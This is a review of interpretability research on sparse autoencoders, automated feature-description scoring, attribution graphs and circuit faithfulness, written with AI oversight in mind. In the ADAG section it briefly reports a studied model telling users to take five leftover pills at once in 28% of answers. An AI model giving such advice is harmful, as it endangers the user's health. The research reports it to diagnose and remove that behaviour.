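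In detection, the model answers only whether the feature fires anywhere in the phrase, so "yes" is correct. In fuzzing, some of the words are highlighted, and the model answers whether they fit the description. It should answer "yes" if "round" is highlighted and "no" if "with" is.

A description can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal documents, but its description is just "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the model can accept every highlighted "the" and reject other highlighted words. In detection, it would have to mark almost any English text as a match. Paulo and colleagues suggest using both scores to check whether the model is right for the right reason.

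Many researchers compute detection scores with *SAEBench*, a collection of eight measures of SAE quality. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe its procedure. For each feature, the model sees 14 snippets: two that activate the feature most strongly, two more chosen from its other activations, and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of correct answers. Because a typical feature fires on very few random snippets, a model can do fairly well by always saying "no". Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

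balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating snippets accepted + share of other snippets rejected)

If none of the random snippets activates the feature, the two measures compare like this:

| Model's answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to all 14 snippets | 71% | 50% |
| "Yes" to three of the four activating snippets and one of the other ten | 86% | 82.5% |
| All correct | 100% | 100% |

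In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average score of 0.839 for a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B. That equals 11.7 correct answers out of 14, while answering "no" every time would get about ten right.

All three scores measure when a feature fires, not how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. But its effect is easy to describe, so an overseer might still want to know about it.

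### Scores at different active counts

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B and calculated detection scores with 32 and 128 active features. Ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower at 128 than at 32. A new design, HierarchicalTopK, scored almost the same at both.

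An ordinary TopK SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations using all k features. HierarchicalTopK is also trained to reconstruct them using only the strongest feature, the strongest two, and so on, and its loss is the average of the errors for every number of features from 1 to k. Suppose k is 2, and one SAE has an error of 9 with its strongest feature alone and 1 with both, while another has errors of 4 and 2. The first SAE has the lower loss under ordinary training (1 versus 2), but the second has the lower loss under hierarchical training (3 versus 5).

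Two SAEs with 128 active features can score differently, so the active count doesn't determine the score by itself. How an SAE divides the reconstruction among its active features seems to matter too. From the strongest active features to the weakest, the directions became more alike in the ordinary TopK SAE but less alike in the hierarchical one. The weaker features in an ordinary SAE may therefore be partly correcting the stronger ones, which would make them hard to describe separately. Balagansky and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say user studies are needed to confirm the scores.

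A much larger set of SAEs shows a similar decline. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six settings for the number of active features, from about 50 to 820. In general, scores fell gradually as that number rose.

Part of this decline may come from how the test treats weak activations. *SAEBench* counts a snippet as activating if the feature reaches just 1% of its strength on its strongest snippet. Raising k lets more features fire weakly, and weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, as with the feature for Python documentation. A feature could keep the same strong activations and still score worse because it also fires weakly on unrelated text. A person who ignored the weak activations might understand the feature just as well as before.

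The SAE's design can also change the score considerably. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, TopK SAEs averaged 0.876 and BatchTopK SAEs 0.921, although the two designs differ only in whether they fix the number of active features per token or per batch. The gap was almost the same when the researchers replaced the judge, GPT-5-mini, with the larger GPT-5.

*SAEBench* released more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for comparisons like these. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page says SAEs usually have 20 to 200 active features. In that range, it reports, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on three tests of whether changing some features affects one concept without disturbing others. The page doesn't list the automated score among their strengths, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that less absorption didn't bring a higher score.

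### Comparing the scores with people's judgements

Jin and colleagues checked their automated scores against three people recruited at a university. Each person studied the same snippets as the language model, wrote their own description of the feature and predicted which of 15 new snippets would activate it. Each of them did this for 30 features from SAEs with five different active counts, making 450 predictions.

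| Person | Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini's | Correlation between the person's scores and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

The 97.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks. In the printed example, nine of the 15 snippets contain nothing round in any sense, so almost any two readers would agree on them. The correlation is more informative, because it shows whether the features that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A correlation of 0.74 means the model's scores account for about 55% of the variation in a person's scores. With only 30 features, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

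The check is reasonable evidence that a language model can replace people on this task. It can't show that the task measures understanding, because the people and the model did the same thing with the same examples. If those examples leave out half of what activates a feature, both will write incomplete descriptions, which may still agree perfectly. If the researchers divided the features evenly, there were also only about six for each active count, too few to tell whether people find features clearer when fewer are active.

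The pipeline's scores also depend on how well the first model describes a feature, so a clear feature will score badly if its description is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem by scoring features without written descriptions, and compares its scores with human evaluations.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. People usually judge a description only against the images that activate a neuron most. Suppose 40 of 100 images show animals, ten of them dogs, and a neuron fires on all ten dogs and nothing else. The description "animal" fits every activating image, so people who see only those will rate it highly, even though the other 30 animal images don't activate the neuron. Across all 100 images, the correlation between "shows an animal" and "activates the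 neuron" is only 0.41, whereas for "dog" it is 1.

Using people to measure this correlation is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three people label every image in their dataset would cost about $600 for a single description of a single neuron. Human error is an even bigger obstacle when a concept is rare. Their raters made mistakes about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as lizards. If 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard, raters with that error rate would correctly label 87 of them but would also report lizards in 1,287 images that have none.

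The researchers cut the number of labels they needed by a factor of about 30 by mostly showing people the most informative images, such as those that strongly activated the neuron and that an image model rated as likely to contain the concept. They then corrected for this uneven sampling. When combining the ratings, they also accounted for errors and for how likely the concept was to begin with, which cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. The study's cost fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

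The study used this method to compare ways of describing neurons in two vision models. Weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", were the most accurate, ahead of sentences written by language models. The more accurate descriptions were therefore not simple labels, though the study did not test which kind people could use more easily. It also used ordinary neurons, which are more likely than SAE features to respond to several unrelated things.

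### Scoring well without reading the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the same score couldn't be reached without it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether simple rules that ignored both the description and the text could do as well as language models. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features, stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Each test had 20 snippets that activated the feature and five that didn't.

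The highlighting in these tests accidentally revealed the answers. In an activating snippet, the software highlighted every token with at least 30% of the snippet's maximum strength. In the others, it highlighted a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in an activating snippet, rounded up. Suppose the strengths in each activating snippet are 10, 4, 2 and 1. Two tokens reach the 30% threshold, so an activating snippet has two highlights, but four tokens are active, so the other snippets have four. Anyone who notices this can answer correctly by counting highlights. In the real data, activating snippets averaged 1.9 highlights and the others averaged 3.6.

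| Method | Reads the description? | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Yes | 0.838 |
| Counting highlights, given the number in non-activating snippets | No | 0.969 |
| Counting highlights, without being given that number | No | 0.905 |
| Checking whether the middle token has a highlight | No | 0.979 |

Language models don't normally receive the number of highlights in the non-activating snippets, so the 0.969 relies on extra information. Chen found the rule that scored 0.905 only after looking at the data, but then confirmed it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The result for features from Gemma was inconclusive, with only 27 tests.

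Simulation scores have a similar flaw. Most of the stored snippets are 17 tokens long and have their strongest activation in the middle. Predicting an activation on only the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.73, while Jev, a commercial model that read the descriptions, scored 0.48. When Chen cut new snippets at random positions, the correlation for the middle-token guess fell to almost zero. Jev scored 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with descriptions of other features, so the descriptions contain real information.

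Language models don't necessarily use the shortcut. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of snippet had the same pattern of highlights, which reduced the counting rule's accuracy to chance. The score from a Llama model, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. The difference between two dictionaries of different sizes, which other researchers had published as 0.03, changed by 0.004.

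Chen therefore concludes that we can learn little about a description from the level of its score, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. A preregistered test did not show that the flaw in simulation scores changes the order of features. But the test was weak. When Chen deliberately added the flaw to half the features in a real dataset, the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts.

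The highlighting problem doesn't affect Balagansky and colleagues' comparison, because *SAEBench* shows the snippets without highlights. Their result has other limits, including how much the score varies at random.

### Random variation and misleading averages

Chanin scored the same Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The scores varied enough that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, TopK and BatchTopK differ by 0.045, well above this threshold, but the other four designs differ from one another by less than 0.012, which could be due to chance.

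Chanin also trained each of four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times to see which measures could distinguish them. The automated score could not do so reliably because it varied too much between training runs and between points in the same run. Researchers often compare designs about this similar, so if they rely on a single score for each, they could pick a winner by luck.

Chanin could use artificial data with known features to check whether SAEs that scored higher on some other measures had learned more accurate features. This check isn't possible for the automated score, because artificial features have no text for a language model to describe.

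An average score can also hide problems with the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang ranked features by their share of the total activation and scored them with a stricter test. Their judge was given three snippets that activated a feature weakly, moderately and strongly, and had to order them by activation strength using only the feature's description. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The judge got it right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

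The difference is small, but an average that counts every feature equally gives a feature active on one in a thousand tokens as much weight as one active on half of them. Lower active counts tend to concentrate activation in fewer features, so this weighting may make very sparse SAEs look more readable than they are in use.

Yes-or-no scores also don't measure how strongly a feature activates. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one that swapped the strong and moderate activations. The correct description scored higher on their ordering test every time, but on yes-or-no scoring it did so for at most 22 of the 80. If an attribution graph uses activation strength to show how much a feature matters, its reader could be relying on information that the detection score doesn't test.

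### High scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so their features couldn't reveal learned reasoning. The researchers used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 features from each SAE.

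In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, but the gap was wider in small models. As a control, the researchers replaced every token's input to the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can recognise features with no pattern.

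A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because its activations are still similar each time it processes the same word. An SAE trained on it can learn a feature for the word "round" even if the network doesn't represent the concept of roundness. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

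Features may therefore score well because they are tied to particular words, whether or not they help explain the model. This matters for sparsity because pressure for a low active count encourages narrow features. If an SAE replaces part of a general feature such as "starts with S" with separate features for individual words, each new feature is easy to describe. The average score could then rise even as it becomes harder to see what the model is doing in general. Heap and colleagues did not test this directly. They found similar results at the two active counts they used, 16 and 32.

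They recommend that researchers routinely run the same scoring on a randomised version of the model. If an SAE scores 0.85 on the trained model and 0.83 on the randomised one, most of the 0.85 does not reflect what the model learned.

### Whether higher scores mean more useful features

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher automated scores were better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For example, strengthening a "cake" feature should make the model write about cake. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

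steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a garbled sentence scores 0 even if it mentions cake.

The researchers then compared every pair of SAEs to see whether the one with the higher automated score also steered better. They summarised the results with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Across all 90 SAEs, the correlation was 0.30, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

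The link was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features:

| Active features per token | Rank correlation between automated score and steering score |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers just 15 SAEs, and only the correlation for 50 active features is statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests that an automated score is a better guide to usefulness when few features are active. For SAEs with hundreds of active features, the score is almost no help in predicting which ones are better for steering.

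Steering worked poorly overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models. Wang and colleagues raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40 by selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. They report that the link with interpretability then disappeared, with a correlation of −0.07.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the −0.07 measures how automated scores relate to each SAE's percentage improvement from selection, not to how well it steered afterwards. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 improves by 100%, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.45 improves by only 50% but still steers better. The more interpretable SAEs could therefore have started and stayed ahead while showing smaller percentage gains.

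## Circuit size, grouping and labels

Automated scores rate features one at a time, but a model's answer usually depends on many features acting together. An overseer who wants to know how the model reached an answer needs a circuit, and researchers often judge circuits by how few nodes and edges they have. Researchers have used small circuits to work out some simple behaviours in detail and to predict mistakes. But a circuit's size depends heavily on what researchers count, leave out and group together, and even a tiny circuit can take a day to understand.

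### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models that were sparse from the start, rather than using an SAE to produce a sparse description of an existing model. The models were small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and they learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

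The researchers measured interpretability mainly by counting edges. A node in these circuits is a very small part of the network, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones). An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. They then took the geometric mean of the edge counts, which one large circuit affects less than it would the ordinary average. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

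Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model. The two models predicted their training text about equally well, so the difference doesn't just reflect a weaker model. Removing just the circuit for a task severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that task, so the model does seem to rely on these circuits.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the other neuron. The model writes a double mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

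Someone who understands these steps can predict the effect of a change, such as flipping the sign of the copied value. Gao and colleagues made a similar change in a dense model that they had linked to a sparse one. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the quote-type value in the sparse model to the one for a single mark, and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark.

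The circuit is easy to follow partly because it covers only one of the tasks its parts perform. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a researcher-day, including removing leftover nodes and checking their descriptions of the rest. That is a long time for nine edges, and most of it presumably went on working out what the nodes mean, which an edge count doesn't measure.

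The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit is that they could use it to predict a mistake by the model. In the bracket-counting task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. A simplified drawing of the circuit has seven nodes and four edges. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

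The average falls as the text gets longer, so this method should fail on long lists. Suppose each open bracket has a strength of 1, every other token has a strength of 0 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, and the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues found that both this model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake on long nested lists. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before an ordinary list.

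An overseer needs to make this kind of prediction about new inputs. However, the people who predicted these failures had spent a day on the circuit, and they did not test whether anyone else could make such predictions from the drawing. The drawing of the bracket circuit also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. Draye, Lei and colleagues instead adapted existing models with up to 7 billion parameters (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025). They trained each model to use fewer attention connections between tokens while keeping its loss close to the original. The largest model kept 0.44% of these connections, and its loss rose only from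 2.25 to about 2.29. On some tasks, the circuits that explained 90% of a model's preference for the right answer had up to 100 times fewer edges than before. But only the attention connections became sparse, so the neurons may be as hard to interpret as before. The researchers also did not test whether people found the circuits easier to understand.

### Whether single weights have a clear purpose

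If sparse circuits are easier to understand because their connections are simple, people should be able to say briefly what each connection is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this automatically in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules in code to describe where the weight mattered. For example, a rule might pick out every word right after a quotation mark.

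A good rule applies everywhere the weight matters and nowhere else. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts this increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.008, those places account for 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 here. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule scored at least 0.75, and no rule could apply to more than half of all tokens.

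| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. By the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model. The model trained on Python had an even larger share, but that may be because code has more regular patterns than stories.

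Even in that model, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable short description. Some may have a purpose that takes longer to describe, and others may have too little effect to measure well. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not check whether people could use them.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Attribution graphs don't require a specially trained model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds them with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder has a dictionary of features, but its features replace the model's neurons, and each can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

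For a single prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

input to a feature = sum of (strength of each earlier node × weight of its connection)

If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature. The contributions add up, so a reader can see which earlier nodes mattered most. But another prompt has different attention patterns, so its edges can differ. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to some tokens and not others.

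The full graph is far too large to read. The transcoder for Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, so a 20-token prompt would have about 4,700 feature activations. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives a usual range of 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt. A graph can have millions of edges.

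Researchers therefore prune the graph, removing the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. What remains is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They give an example of one prompt pruned to four different sizes:

| Nodes left | Completeness |
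|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that the graph accounts for, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the output. The rest of the input comes from pruned nodes and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The table shows how much of the computation is unexplained at each graph size, but not which size helps a reader most.

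Completeness can also make a long chain of steps look better explained than it is. If 80% of the input at every step comes from known nodes, completeness is 0.8, but over three steps only 51% (0.8³) of the influence on the output comes from the prompt along fully known paths. Ameisen and colleagues measure this share with a replacement score. On one prompt, a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, while one made with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37, although their completeness was almost the same (0.80 and 0.78).

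Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the average path through the graph, from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This should help readers, since people make more mistakes on decision trees when they have more steps to follow. But a path can also become shorter because the graph leaves out something the model does. When a model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", the layer-by-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer and no longer showed this interaction with the Denmark features. If the original model works the way the layer-by-layer graph shows, the simpler cross-layer graph is less faithful.

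### Supernodes and the time it takes to read a graph

People group the features in a pruned graph into supernodes to make it readable. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one supernode because only the word's initial D matters here. On another prompt, the differences between the features might matter. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

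Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They grouped features into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with the "capital" features to produce "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips this reasoning.

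They tested the diagram by changing features inside the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it name things that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so the results could not have influenced those choices.

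A diagram like this has few enough boxes for most readers to keep in mind, and predictions based on it turn out to be right. However, Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications and say that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The work is also slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time at one to two researcher-hours per graph. Birardi and Paulo say about two hours, and Anthropic says a few. If one graph takes one to two hours, a quarter of attempts succeed and failures take as long as successes, a satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours on average. The researchers judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, which doesn't test whether they could predict the model's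 behaviour better than before.

### Automatic grouping and labelling

Patel and colleagues tried to save this time by having a language model group the features. The model first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the words it makes more or less likely. It then proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or removes supernodes. A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

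The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model wrote a description of each supernode, then used it to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of that supernode. In a second test, the model was given ten texts and had to find the five that activated the supernode's features.

| Who formed the groups | Features grouped | Supernodes | Found the member feature | Found the activating texts |
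|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The language model's advantage in finding features is partly circular, because it formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test used. The text scores are a fairer comparison, and they are about the same for the language model's groups and people's groups. Neither test used people's own labels, since a language model described their groups too. People may also group features by their role in a prompt, as with the features for "digital", and neither test rewards that.

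The table also shows that the language model grouped nearly eight times as many features when it used all of them as when it used the top 50, but produced only about one more supernode. Two diagrams with eight supernodes each could therefore summarise very different amounts of computation.

On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about states and half about countries, the method found a supernode for the middle step in 97. People who reviewed the other three found that in two, the right features were in the graph but the method had not grouped them. In the third, pruning had removed the features or they had never been in the graph. The method also found these supernodes on questions that the model got wrong, so an overseer who sees "Texas" in the diagram can't assume that the model will answer "Austin".

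The labels worked less well for arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found them too coarse to capture what the model was doing. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, some features compute the approximate total while others compute its last digit, 5. A supernode labelled "numbers" would hide this difference.

*ADAG* groups features by what they do instead of by their written descriptions. For each feature, it records which words in the prompt activated the feature and which possible next words the feature made more or less likely. It puts features with similar records in the same group, and language models then label each group's inputs and outputs separately. On the Dallas question, the model (Llama 3.1 8B) initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the group for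 the first word of a capital city made the model answer "Texas".

The researchers also compared the language model's labels with an expert's, using eight groups that people had formed for this circuit. Each label's simulation score measures how well a second language model could use it to predict the group's inputs or outputs. The expert's and the language model's labels scored about the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the language model's scored higher for outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). The language model's scores come from the best of 20 attempts, which gives it an advantage if the expert wrote only one label for each group. The scores also measure how useful the labels are to another language model, and an overseer might find different labels useful.

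A label can be misleading even when the group has a strong effect. *ADAG* studied a prompt that sometimes makes the model tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of answers, and in none after the researchers switched off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders". Despite the medical label, the researchers think the group is responsible for following instructions in general, so switching it off could affect much more than medical advice.

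Using several prompts can make labels more accurate. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that was most active on the word "is" in the Dallas question, which suggests that it detects that word. On five related prompts, it was most active on various small words, and the strongest activation came just before "capital". They therefore labelled it "say capital", which describes what it does much better.

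### Small circuits without an SAE

Researchers usually build circuits from SAE or transcoder features because they expect neurons to give large, unreadable ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can give circuits just as small. They used the grammar task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and measured faithfulness as

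faithfulness = (C − B) / (M − B)

M is how strongly the full model prefers the right verb, C is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and B is the preference when the researchers replace every node with its average. If M is 4, C is 3.6 and B is 0, faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons were enough for a circuit with almost perfect faithfulness, matching the circuits made from SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the outputs of each neuron layer, which mix many neurons together. Counting the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features. These improvements came entirely from changes in what the researchers counted and how they searched, since the model stayed the same.

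Neurons gave small circuits without any SAE, which weakens the case for using a low active count to get them. Circuits of neurons also need no error nodes, because neurons are part of the original model. But a circuit of 200 neurons may be harder to read than one of 200 features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored much better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Neither group of researchers had people try to understand both kinds of circuit.

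Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the strength of the neurons in five groups changed the model's answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. One neuron alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions, but its automatic description was only that it fires on "is" when the text refers to state capitals. The researchers admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

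### What a small circuit can leave out

A simple diagram can pass experimental tests even when it leaves out most of the computation. In Birardi and Paulo's study, the Gemma-2-2B graph for the Dallas question had 1,182 features. A public version annotated by people keeps 21 of them, grouped into five supernodes. Its replacement score is 0.30, so about 70% of the influence on the answer comes through parts the diagram doesn't show. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method kept 458 features, grouped into eight supernodes, and scored 0.53.

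They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states, by suppressing features for the original state and strengthening those for Texas. They counted a state as a success if changing any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked. The human groups succeeded for 38 states and the automatic ones for 40, while random features never did. The 21 features clearly matter, but this kind of success doesn't show that a diagram is close to complete. The automatic method was less reliable on some other subjects. It redirected answers in 73% of swaps between states but only 19% of swaps between paintings, where the model had to name the painter.

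Ameisen and colleagues often deliberately left "boring" but necessary features out of their simplified diagrams, such as one that recognises a maths problem. For this reason, they did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain. Omitting these features is reasonable when the aim is to show an interesting mechanism, but an overseer needs to see them if a model fails because it misclassifies a question.

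Error nodes are harder to deal with because nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a small model's neurons with transcoder features, its most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Adding error nodes makes the graph match the model exactly on the prompt it describes, but the match doesn't carry over to changed inputs. When the researchers altered the features, the effects in the graph and in the model were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar in the layers after that.

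A circuit that covers many prompts can also merge several mechanisms into one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. They limited each circuit to 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
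|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is no larger than the others and works for both tasks, but 15% of its edges belong only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 28% to both. Someone who read it as a single mechanism would look for a connection between addition and boxes that may not exist. Two separate circuits would contain more edges in total but would probably be easier to understand.

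A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on another version. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four tasks and found a circuit for each version. Each circuit also worked for the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. For example, one model's circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. An overseer who tested the circuit only on questions about the first object would miss this drop.

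Two circuits of the same size can also differ in how well they reproduce a model's behaviour, and the one with the better faithfulness score doesn't always reproduce it better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally sized circuits found by four automated methods. They scored each circuit's faithfulness in a common way, by measuring how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then tested whether its answers to new prompts matched the model's or, for one task, were correct. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse on this test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

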